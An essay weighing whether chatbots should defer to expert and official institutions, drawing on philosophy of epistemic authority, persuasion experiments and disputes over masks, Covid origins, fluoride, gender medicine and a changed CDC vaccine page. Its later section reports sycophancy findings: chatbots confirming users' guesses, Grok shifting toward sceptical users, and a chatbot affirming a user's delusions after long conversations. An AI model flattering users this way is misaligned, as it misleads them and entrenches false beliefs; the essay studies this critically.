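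Zagzebski accepts that an outrageous claim can end someone's authority. If a physician told a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient would trust her own belief that the dose was too high more than she trusted the physician. Lackey asks how the instruction could seem outrageous to a patient who had set aside everything else she knew about pills, as preemption requires. Preemption also gives no way to choose between two authorities who disagree, because choosing means weighing evidence. A person who grew up among white supremacists might conscientiously judge the group's teachings to be the best guide to the truth, and on Zagzebski's account it could then be rational to believe them.

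Another objection to preemption, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), is that a layperson who already agrees with the authority would have to replace her own good reasons with the bare fact that the authority believes the same thing. Grundmann's *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) nevertheless holds that people should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons about the subject.

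Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony people weigh with everything else they know, as a jury does. On her view, an adviser must be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, an oncologist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a competent colleague's word. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is true, but she has not seen the test results and could not explain it.

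A chatbot that passes on the dental associations' opinion without their reasons leaves the resident in much the same position as Matilda's patient, at least until she asks another question. A chatbot that treated the associations as advisers would give their conclusion a lot of weight but also describe the evidence.

### From experts to a default answer

These arguments support a chatbot's deference to institutions only on factual questions where experts are more reliable than laypeople. Someone must also be able to identify those experts, and the institutions must report their views faithfully.

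How much more reliable experts are than novices depends on the subject. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts making judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices and have much the same biases. A dentist examining a child can see whether a tooth has decayed, but has less reason to be confident about how much tooth decay the town will have in twenty years. Scored forecasts are one way to test such predictions.

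Expertise can also be narrower than a credential suggests. Levy describes how the writer Naomi Wolf misread the phrase "death recorded" in nineteenth-century court records. In a book based on her Oxford doctorate, she took it to mean that men had been executed, and a prominent human rights lawyer had read it the same way. A cultural historian pointed out to Wolf on the radio that the phrase meant a death sentence that the court imposed in name only.

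*Second-Order Assessment of Scientific Expert Claims and Sharing Epistemic Burdens* argues that laypeople find it harder to identify experts than Anderson supposes, and asks experts to do more of the work. A chatbot could do some of this work by looking up who founded an organisation, how many members it has and whether other researchers use its findings. But signs of expertise can mislead models too, as the experiment with notes about a "verified source" showed.

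An institution's statement adds another link to Hardwig's chain, since the resident now has to trust the institution's account of what the experts think. Suppose that the expert consensus on a yes-or-no question is right 90% of the time, and that an institution reports the consensus correctly 90% of the time. Its statements will be right 82% of the time, which includes the few cases where two mistakes cancel out:

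0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Incentives to exaggerate give us reason to expect some loss of accuracy at this step. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete for funding may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders, and Levy points out that universities gain money and students by overstating their staff's expertise. A model that can read the underlying research can bypass some of these intermediaries.

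### What the council has to decide

Whether a town *should* fluoridate its water is only partly a factual question, so it fails the last condition. Anderson holds that scientists have no special expertise on value judgements, and that citizens may criticise a scientific theory for leaving out values that matter to them. Suppose everyone on the council accepts that fluoridation would prevent 300 cavities a year and that one resident in five objects to it. Further study of fluoride would not show who is right if one member votes for it because they care most about children's teeth and another votes against it because they think a town needs stronger grounds to override residents' objections.

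Values also affect the part of the question that looks factual. Lacey argues in *How Trustworthy and Authoritative Is Scientific Input into Public Policy Deliberations?* that they influence which risks people consider and how much support a claim about risk needs before it decides a policy. Suppose toxicologists put the chance that 0.7 milligrams slightly lowers IQ at 5%. If the council considers that harm 10 times as bad as losing the dental benefit, the expected harm is half the benefit (0.05 × 10 = 0.5), and the town should fluoridate. At 50 times as bad, the expected harm is 2.5 times the benefit, and the town should not fluoridate.

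The toxicologists can supply the 5% but not the 10 or the 50. An association that calls the level "safe" has made both kinds of judgement, and a chatbot that repeats the word passes on both judgements.

Levy, who wants people to defer to climate scientists, leaves more room for doubt about governments' response to COVID-19. Epidemiologists had no special knowledge of how lockdowns would affect jobs or mental health, and harm to either can also kill people. He cites estimates that the recession after the 2008 financial crash led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. He also thinks a consensus is reliable only after all the relevant disciplines have tested it for a long time, which had not happened with COVID-19. Even so, he thinks most individuals would probably do better to defer than to make up their own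 minds.

A chatbot can follow the same division between facts and policy, as the constructed fluoride answer mostly does.

### When the model is the expert

Hardwig's argument applies to people who cannot assess the evidence for themselves, and chatbots increasingly can. Current models are trained on much of the published literature, and by late 2026 the strongest often match or exceed specialists. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that people who serve as experts should still aim to judge the evidence for themselves. One reason is that a capable model may find a mistake if it checks an agency's reasoning, but adds nothing if it only repeats the agency's opinion.

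A model's own judgement would be most useful where official advice is out of date or where agencies disagree. On fluoride and IQ, the model could compare the doses and methods in the studies instead of choosing between the American Academy of Pediatrics and the National Toxicology Program by reputation. It would still have to trust the researchers who measured the children's exposure, much as the 99 physicists had to trust one another.

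Users would then need reasons to trust the model, and most of Goldman's five kinds of evidence are weak here. A model can argue fluently for almost anything, so fluency is a poor sign of expertise. Agreement between several models adds little if they learned from the same text and make the same mistakes. Benchmarks are a form of credential, but a model that scores well in one subject may not do well in another. The model's developer also has commercial interests. A track record on similar questions would be better evidence, but on many disputed matters it would take years to collect.

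The other concern is that one system's judgement can reach everyone, though copying a good source is not harmful in itself. If the eleven experts all repeated a model half the time, and that model was right 90% of the time, their majority would be right about 83% of the time, up from 75%.

But suppose that 1,000 towns face the same technical question and each consults its own independent panel of eleven. About 250 towns will get the answer wrong, and their residents can compare their results with those of the other 750. If every town asks the same model instead, the average number of mistaken towns falls to 100, but there is a one in ten chance that every town is wrong, leaving no town with the right answer for comparison. The higher average accuracy is probably worth that risk for a decision that towns can easily reverse. The risk is harder to accept when the harm would take decades to appear.

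A chatbot that always repeats one agency spreads that agency's mistakes as widely as it would spread its own. But outsiders can read the agency's report and challenge it in public, while a model's judgement may appear only in private chats. In *Consensus machines* (The Climate Brink, 2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather welcomes the prospect that widely used models will give people a shared set of facts, and the philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar argument. Hausfather also warns that developers can tamper with their models' answers, and such tampering would be harder to spot in a model with more freedom to depart from expert opinion.

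One way to limit both risks is for the model to report the experts' view and its own judgement separately. An invented example might read:

> Dental associations consider 0.7 milligrams per litre safe. I'm less certain about the effect on IQ, because the studies that found an effect involved more than twice that level, and there is little data on your level.

A resident could follow the associations anyway, and a toxicologist who thought the model was wrong would know which claim to dispute.

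## Whether chatbots move people towards expert opinion

If chatbots' default answers follow expert opinion, the people who use them may come to follow it too. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, predicted this in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026). He thinks social media shifted influence away from experts and language models are shifting some of it back. He calls the language models' effect "technocratising", a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the essay.

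Editors and broadcasters once decided which views reached a large audience, but social media let people publish without them. Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, argues that this change mostly revealed and normalised beliefs that many people already held. On this account, populists gained support because voters encountered views that elites had kept out and could organise around them.

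Williams expects language models to have the opposite effect, partly for commercial reasons. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his argument that companies hope to make huge profits from "expert-level intelligence", which gives them a reason to avoid partisan or false answers. Legal and reputational risks give them further reason to do so.

He also thinks that models explain expert opinion better than experts do. A resident who has read that fluoride is a poison can ask a chatbot ten follow-up questions and get a patient answer to each. If a toxicologist corrected her at a town meeting, she might feel humiliated and refuse to change her mind, but in a private chat she can change it without embarrassment.

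According to Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says he believes it mainly because of his own extensive use of language models. He expects an effect only "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics. He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably do much more to reduce right-wing populism.

The commercial argument is the easiest part to dispute. Brady and Finkel point out in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that a free, ad-funded product makes money by capturing attention. A law firm will not pay for a model that invents cases, but someone using a free chatbot may keep coming back to one that flatters them.

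### Lippmann's bureaus and network television

Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed over a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for citizens to understand from experience, so he wanted organisations that would gather facts scientifically and explain them to officials and the public. Williams thinks Western countries built something like this after the Second World War, as they expanded their civil services and science agencies and journalism became a profession. He thinks chatbots share a weakness of Lippmann's plan, which relied on experts to serve the public interest. Hvylya quotes him as saying that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", and models that spread it might reduce the diversity of views in society.

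Chatbots only partly resemble the bureaus Lippmann wanted. The bureaus would have gathered facts as well as explained them, whereas chatbots mostly explain what other people have found. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) warns that chatbots are already taking revenue from the news organisations that gather facts.

Williams builds on a related claim from Matthews's *Pro-social media*. Matthews divides communication technologies into "diverging" ones, which give people more conflicting accounts of the world, and "converging" ones, which bring their accounts closer together. His examples of diverging technologies are the printing press and social media, and his main example of a converging one is American network news. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources. Matthews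 thinks language models are a converging technology too, because they give much the same answer to everyone who asks a given question without much context.

People can converge on a view that is inaccurate. In 1961, CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later he could have made the same remarks without trouble. The networks gave their viewers a shared picture of the country, but in doing so they treated a demand for equal rights as too controversial for a reporter to support.

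Matthews illustrates his claim with Grok, which often contradicts Elon Musk's supporters on X. *Fact-check?* (2026) provides more systematic evidence from 1,555,275 requests in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity, another chatbot, to check a claim. The users who asked Grok were more often Republicans and those who asked Perplexity more often Democrats, yet, according to Vox, the two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in few. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers disagreed about two-fifths of the time, there was often no single expert view for users to converge on.

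### The Financial Times test

In March 2026, Burn-Murdoch tested Williams's idea in the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users, which were other language models. Half of these users had no political background, and half had a persona that reflected real Americans' beliefs. According to Hvylya, he matched users to chatbots using YouGov data on which platforms each party's supporters prefer.

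He did not observe how far anyone's opinion moved. According to James Rosen-Birch's critique in UnHerd (2026), he calculated it:

new position = 0.8 × user's first position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

On average, Grok moved users towards the centre-right. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left, all by similar amounts. Every chatbot moved hardliners on both sides towards the centre, even when it had information about their politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism. These claims are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

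Much of this result comes from the formula, under which any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer brings users 20% closer together, whatever the answer is. Suppose a scale runs from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and a chatbot is at −2. A user at −10 moves to −8.4 and a user at +10 moves to +7.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16. A chatbot at −10 would also shrink the gap to 16.

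The test measures where the chatbots stand and how far they shift towards the user's position. If the chatbot at −2 had moved halfway towards each user, to −6 and +4, the gap would have shrunk only to 18. A chatbot that copied its users completely would not have moved them at all. Hardliners did move inwards, which is some evidence that the chatbots did not simply repeat their users' politics.

Rosen-Birch objects that nothing supports the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch cited a study in *Science*, but its researchers had instructed chatbots to persuade people and were comparing methods of persuasion. An ordinary chatbot answering a question about taxes has no such instruction. If the true figure were 2%, the gap in the example would shrink only from 20 to 19.6.

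The simulated users are another weak point. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, asked 18 models to imitate respondents to the same election survey. The models' performance varied a lot, was poor for population subgroups and depended heavily on prompt wording. Rosen-Birch adds that models tend to be agreeable, so one model yielding to another is weak evidence of how a person would react.

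What counts as extreme depends on the survey questions. The blogger at From Arse to Elbow, who discussed the data with Burn-Murdoch online, reports that the questions were designed to accentuate differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the far-left position was roughly Barack Obama's. Moving someone away from that end of the scale could therefore mean persuading them against a mainstream party's programme. The scale also doesn't show where experts stand, and they may agree on a position far from the midpoint between the two parties.

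Other tests suggest that a chatbot's political position depends on the task. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that in the Swedish election study, the five models other than Grok usually landed near the middle of the country's politics. But the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask them whom to vote for.

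### Experiments on real people

For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election. They estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their voting choice.

They then ran an experiment with 1,147 people. Each participant rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale, researched two of the four topics and rated the statements again. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral for their research, and the rest used a search engine. Research widened the gap between ratings of true and false statements by about a quarter of a point. The chatbot and search groups differed by only 0.02 of a point, which is not distinguishable from zero. The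 chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner.

Both groups also moved towards progressive views by about the same amount. A leftward shift after using a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. The shift might come from the facts themselves or from sources that both tools rely on. Neither group's trust in experts, institutions and the media changed measurably, so people can learn accurate information from a chatbot without becoming more deferential.

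These results are less encouraging for Williams than they first appear, because chatbots moved people towards accurate beliefs no further than an older technology did, and the effect was small. If only the 13% of voters in the survey had gained a quarter of a point, the average gain across all voters would have been about 0.03 of a point. But the experiment didn't test Williams's comparison, which is between chatbots and social media. In the survey, 36% had used social media for political information. A fairer test of his claim would have some people replace their usual half-hour of social media with a chatbot.

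Experiments on conspiracy beliefs have found larger effects. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot try to talk more than 2,000 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. In the second study in *Just the Facts* (2026), with 903 participants, dialogue reduced belief by about 9 points among people with low trust in AI and about 12 points among people with high trust, compared with a control group. Even people who distrust AI seem to respond, and the difference between the two groups could be chance.

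This is the best evidence for Williams's view that patient, personal answers can succeed where experts fail. But the participants had agreed to a structured conversation about a belief of their own, with a chatbot instructed to challenge it. Outside a study, people with such beliefs might never ask a chatbot about them, or might stop after the first unwelcome reply.

Chatbots can also move people towards positions other than expert opinion. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes experiments around national elections, including those in Canada and Poland, in which researchers told chatbots to advocate for a candidate. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than supporters did, and facts and evidence were more persuasive than talk about personality. Whether a chatbot moves people towards expert opinion therefore depends on what its developer or the business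 deploying it wants it to argue.

A chatbot's influence also depends on whether people think it is politically biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers warned some participants of such bias before the chatbot tried to correct a misconception, and the warning weakened the correction. People who received the strongest warning rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, a small to moderate effect, and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. If left-wing and right-wing criticisms of default answers become widely known, they could reduce chatbots' influence whether or not the criticisms are correct.

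None of these experiments measures a change in a whole country's opinions. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting change on that scale will be difficult, because most people will go on consuming little political news and AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. The evidence on how long effects last covers months at most and comes from studies of conspiracy beliefs rather than ordinary policy questions.

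### When chatbots agree with the user

Williams and Matthews both acknowledge that flattery could undermine their predictions. A chatbot that tells each user what they want to hear would push users' beliefs further apart and would not consistently favour experts.

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), in which participants tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help. If the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that rise by two", a chatbot that offers 10, 12, 14 seems to confirm the guess, while 3, 8, 21 would show that the guess was too narrow. GPT with its default behaviour had the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. People discovered the rule less often and became too confident.

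In a rule-guessing game, a chatbot's examples can all be correct and still mislead the player. Suppose she thinks her guess and a rival rule are equally likely, and that under the rival rule only one random example in five would fit her guess. If three random examples fit, they would justify odds of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1, in favour of her guess. But if the chatbot chose the examples to fit her guess, they would have fitted under either rule, so the odds should still be even.

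The same thing could happen with credentialed sources. A resident who suspects that fluoride lowers IQ might ask for studies that support her, and a chatbot could list several from good journals, all on exposures above 1.5 milligrams per litre. The chatbot would have deferred to institutions throughout, but its answer would still leave her too confident that the water in her town lowers IQ.

Luettgau and colleagues found less cause for concern. In further experiments with 1,711 people, they told GPT-4o to support participants' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed people's beliefs compared with ordinary GPT-4o. The results may differ from those of the guessing game because the British participants were researching public issues on which they could recognise a weak answer, while the game's players relied on the chatbot for their evidence.

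Studies of short sessions may also miss the worst cases. Vox describes a man who told ChatGPT about his paranoid delusions for months until it began to affirm them. Matthews suspects that this happens to a minority of users after very long conversations, but says he doesn't know. Personal disputes are probably a more common problem, since there is no expert consensus on who was right in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, in which chatbots that sided with users made them less inclined to repair the relationship.

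Newer models differ widely in how easily they give in, as Shapira and colleagues found when they tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Whether chatbots make people's beliefs converge may therefore depend on which model becomes popular.

### Experts and the truth

The British experiment measured how far people moved towards statements that the researchers had classed as true. Experts also accept well-established facts, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot promotes truth or expert opinion when the two differ. Researchers could test this using old official advice that later proved wrong and a model trained only on text written before the correction. If the model moved people towards the mistaken advice as strongly as towards advice that proved correct, its influence would come from conveying the authorities' views and would be only as accurate as those views.

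Even then, people would usually gain. Suppose experts are right on 90 of 100 questions, 1,000 people doubt them on each question, and a chatbot persuades 200 of those doubters each time. Then 18,000 changes of mind would be towards the truth and 2,000 away from it. But on the ten questions where the experts are wrong, a fifth of the people who might have objected would now agree with them, which is the loss of diversity that Williams worries about.

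Chatbots do not always pass on expert opinion. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who found that leading chatbots presented partisan websites' talking points about candidates as neutral news summaries.

Where experts disagree, the result depends on which experts' views the model repeats. A chatbot that repeated the American Academy of Pediatrics' judgments about which fluoride claims are false would move a resident closer to the evidence on cancer but further from it on IQ at high exposures.

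## When institutions are wrong, divided or under political control

An instruction to defer to institutions does not tell a chatbot what to do when they disagree with each other, or when one of them reverses its position. It could mean any of these four rules:

- follow the office: give the current position of the body with legal responsibility for the subject
- follow the consensus: give the view of most qualified researchers, even if the responsible body rejects it
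- follow the best review: give the findings of the most thorough review of the evidence, including how certain the reviewers were
- report the dispute: describe the positions of the bodies that disagree, and choose none of them

Usually the choice of rule makes no difference. Health agencies and researchers agree that smoking causes lung cancer, and reviews support this, so there is no dispute to report. But the rules have led to different answers in at least five public disputes since 2020, and the mistakes in those disputes do not all embarrass the same political side.

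### Masks and the origin of Covid-19

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. The CDC did not recommend masks for healthy people until 3 April, when it advised cloth face coverings in public and cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The World Health Organization did not do so until June. In March, the head of China's national disease control centre had already told the journal *Science* that Americans and Europeans were making a big mistake by not wearing masks.

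The evidence was thin at the time, since most trials had tested masks against influenza and found little effect. It is still mixed. A trial in Bangladesh with about 340,000 people found roughly 9% fewer symptomatic infections in villages that promoted masks, while a Danish trial of about 6,000 people was inconclusive. Officials were wrong to say flatly that masks didn't work when nobody knew, though saying flatly that they did would also have gone beyond the evidence.

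Scientists were overconfident about the origin of the COVID-19 virus. In February 2020, 27 of them condemned "conspiracy theories" that it did not have a natural origin in a statement published in *The Lancet*. In March, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues wrote in *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, published in *Nature Medicine*, that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Some fact-checkers relied on such statements to rate the laboratory theory false. But nobody had direct evidence of how the first person caught the virus. Peter Daszak, who organised the *Lancet* statement, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the journal did not publish a fuller disclosure of his interests until June 2021. In 2023, congressional investigators released messages showing that Andersen and his colleagues had taken the possibility of a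 laboratory accident more seriously in private than their paper suggested.

US intelligence agencies were more cautious in public. On 30 April 2020 they agreed that nobody had engineered the virus but left open whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. That June, a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured animals, but it could not exclude a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. By then the White House had replaced the government's Covid-19 information site with a page that presented a leak as the true origin. A chatbot that followed the US government would have switched from treating the origin as unresolved to presenting a leak as fact, without decisive new evidence.

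### Fluoride and youth gender medicine

On 24 September 2024, a month after the National Toxicology Program published its fluoride review, a federal judge in California, Edward Chen, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre posed an unreasonable risk of lower IQ in children. He ordered the EPA to respond. Chen reasoned that even if harm began only at 4 milligrams per litre, the EPA's usual tenfold safety margin would put the safe level below the recommended one:

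4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 milligrams per litre

Chen added that he had not concluded with certainty that fluoridated water harms public health. The toxicologists found too little data to determine whether 0.7 milligrams causes harm. His ruling is compatible with that finding because he was deciding whether the margin of safety was wide enough. The EPA appealed in January 2025 and announced in April that it would review the science again.

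Researchers who test models can miss such distinctions when they grade answers by expert consensus. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) examines how language models vote on policy proposals and treats votes closer to expert opinion as better. It lists the effectiveness of fluoridation among subjects with a relatively stable consensus, though the researchers caution that a consensus can be wrong. A consensus that fluoride protects teeth does not settle whether it affects IQ. The dental benefit has also shrunk. A 2024 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, estimated from studies since 1975 that fluoridation leads to about one fewer decayed baby tooth for every four children, on average.

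National reviews and medical associations disagree about puberty blockers and hormones for adolescents with gender dysphoria. Sweden's health board concluded in 2022 that the risks probably outweighed the benefits for most of these patients. England's health service stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers in March 2024, and the paediatrician Hilary Cass published her review for it in April. University of York researchers working on that review rated only one of 50 studies of puberty blockers as high quality. The American Academy of Pediatrics had reaffirmed its support for access to treatment in August 2023, while commissioning its own systematic review. In 2025, medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland also supported treatment in individual cases, although they acknowledged that the evidence was weak.

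When the evidence is weak, reviewers cannot tell how much a treatment helps or harms. Doctors still have to compare the risks of treating a distressed adolescent with the risks of waiting, and a review of studies can't replace their judgement.

The US health department (HHS) published its own critical review in May 2025. President Trump had called the treatment "mutilation" in the order requesting the review, and HHS did not name the reviewers at first. These are reasons to doubt that the review is an independent source, but its negative assessment of the evidence is close to what the York researchers had found without such an order.

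### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC's website stated that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. That day the agency changed the page, *Autism and Vaccines*, which now argues that this statement was not evidence-based because researchers have not excluded a link between autism and the vaccines given to infants. The heading is still "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk. According to a note on the page, the CDC kept the heading under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. KFF Health News reports that Cassidy, a Republican physician, supported Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary after Kennedy promised to leave such statements in place.

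The CDC is partly right about the evidence. Reviews in 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little research to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against whooping cough. The old statement covered all vaccines, so it went further than these reviews did. But researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine much more. The CDC acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association between MMR and autism, but discounts the underlying studies as flawed and unable to prove causation.

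KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) points out that the new page omits a Danish study of more than 650,000 children, about 1% of whom received an autism diagnosis. The researchers found no significant difference between children who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 15% fewer diagnoses among vaccinated children to 2% more. At the top of that range, the vaccine would account for:

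0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

This is two extra cases per 10,000 children. A larger study could lower the figure but never prove it is exactly zero. If an agency had to rule out every possible harm before calling a claim evidence-based, it could not call any product safe.

An HHS spokesman told CBS News that the CDC's change to its page on autism and vaccines was a "common-sense update" that reflected a commitment to transparency. *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* reports many concerns from autism researchers about the page's credibility. In CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cites 40 high-quality studies of 5.6 million people that found no link between vaccines and autism. The WHO reaffirmed that finding in December, according to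 Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026).

### What each rule would have produced

| Question and date | Follow the office | Follow the consensus | Follow the best review | Report the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should healthy people wear masks? (March 2020) | No in the US, yes in China | No clear consensus | Uncertain | US and Chinese officials disagree |
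| Did Covid-19 come from a laboratory? (April 2020) | Possibly, by accident | No | No thorough review yet | Leading papers dismiss an accident, but US intelligence agencies do not |
| Does fluoride at 0.7 mg/L lower IQ? (late 2024) | CDC: safe; court: unreasonable risk | Unsettled | Too little data | The court and the health agencies disagree |
| Should adolescents receive puberty blockers? (mid-2024) | Not routinely in England; varies by US state | Divided | Benefits and harms uncertain | National reviews and US associations disagree |
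| Do vaccines cause autism? (late 2025) | Not ruled out | No | No for MMR; too little research on some others | The CDC disagrees with the WHO and pediatricians |

Following the best review works well in most of these cases, if the chatbot also reports the reviewers' uncertainty. Its main weakness is that thorough reviews take time. None existed on the origin of Covid-19 in April 2020, and the National Toxicology Program released a draft of its fluoride review in 2019 but the final version only in 2024. Reporting the dispute makes it easier to avoid false statements, but on vaccines it could make one agency's revised page seem as well supported as decades of research. The chatbot also has to decide whose views to include. An American who asked about masks in March 2020 would have learned more from an answer that included the views of Chinese officials.

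### How chatbots answered after the change

No published test appears to have asked the same chatbot the same autism question before and after the CDC changed its page, but tests from 2026 give some idea of which rule chatbots follow.

In September 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that runs on Gemini and Grok. It is advertised as answering only from official sources, so it comes close to deferring to official institutions by design. CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* describes 37 questions that the physician Céline Gounder sent the chatbot. On vaccines and autism, the chatbot found that CDC pages contradicted one another, since some still reported no link. It quoted both versions without choosing between them and mentioned that health officials in New York and Colorado rejected the new wording.

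According to its own answers, the America.gov chatbot settles such conflicts by giving priority to the agency in charge of a programme, then to the most recent official source. This led to an error about the hepatitis B vaccine. The CDC stopped recommending a dose for every newborn in December 2025, but a federal judge, Brian Murphy, paused the change on 16 March 2026, which restored the earlier advice. Gounder asked about the vaccine in three ways, and each time the chatbot relied on the December documents without mentioning the court. A chatbot can't reliably defer to an agency without current information about which of the agency's decisions are in force.

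*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports an informal test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT cited the CDC for the recommendation of two measles doses, but on autism it answered that the best available evidence showed the vaccine was not a cause. It seems to have based the second answer on research rather than the agency's position, although it may have found an older CDC page. When the testers asked for key papers on the vaccine's risks, ChatGPT said it would separate real adverse effects from retracted findings but listed no papers, so a parent could not have used the answer to check its conclusion.

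*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared six systems' answers about vaccine safety in general. Another model, GPT-5.5, scored the answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the research consensus). When users revealed nothing about their views, GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma averaged between 9.6 and 10, Claude 8.4 and Grok 7.0. Claude's average rose to at least 9.87 for every group of users who stated a view, including sceptics. Grok's fell to 5.2 for strongly sceptical users and 3.7 for moderately sceptical ones, a shift towards the user's view that none of the four rules would justify. The study used only one judge and did not ask about the CDC's page.

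In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths they were given. All three models came out before November 2025, so they could have found the CDC's new page only through web search. Future models will learn from text that includes it. Researchers could then test whether the agency's name affects a model's answers by showing it the old and new wording with the source names swapped, so that the CDC appears to deny a link and a campaign group appears to leave the question open.

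### Choosing between institutions

In early 2026, a parent asking which vaccines a child should have could have received several official answers. The CDC changed the whole childhood schedule that January following an order from Trump, according to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health*. The American Academy of Pediatrics then published a competing schedule, and an HHS spokesperson replied that the academy was angry about losing "corporate influence" over recommendations (Axios' *Doctors offer rival childhood vaccine schedule to Trump administration's* (2026)). By 20 January, advice in 28 states differed from federal guidance on at least some childhood vaccines, according to a KFF count reported in ABC7's *Doctors are ignoring new federal vaccine recommendations*. Murphy's order in March then restored the earlier federal schedule.

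Federal agencies can also differ from each other. The Independent Medical Alliance, a group critical of Covid-19 vaccines, complains in its statement *Court-Ordered Confusion* that the CDC recommends the 2026–27 shot for all adults while the Food and Drug Administration has approved it only for people over 64 and those at high risk. The group blames the court case for the difference. Whatever one thinks of the group's medical claims, a model told to follow the government would have to decide which agency to follow.

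This creates a problem for both sides of the argument about default answers. A right-wing critic could object that an elected president's health secretary changed the official position and ChatGPT still sided with the medical profession. That fairly describes the answer on autism, and it fits the complaint that chatbots defer to universities and professional bodies better than the left-wing complaint that they repeat the government. But the critic also has to explain why an appointed official should settle a question about the causes of autism, since an election can give a government authority over the vaccine schedule without making its claims about biology more accurate.

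When institutions disagree, defenders of deference cannot just advise people to trust them. To justify siding with the pediatricians over the CDC on autism, they have to cite evidence such as the Danish study. A model that sides with the pediatricians for the same reason is judging evidence as well as deferring. Anthropic's rule that Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even against official bodies, permits this choice but includes no method for making it.

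### Signs that should lower trust

Goldman's advice to examine experts' interests and track records applies to institutions too, but an institution can change quickly when new people take control of it. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, an article in the vaccine-critical newsletter tdefender, reports that he cited their financial ties to drug companies. If those ties had biased the members' advice, replacing the members could have made the committee more reliable, so the dismissals alone don't prove that it got worse. The replacements' qualifications matter more. Murphy ruled that some of the replacements lacked the expertise the law requires. One of them, Retsef Levi, objected that a judge was in no position to assess their expertise. The government has appealed.

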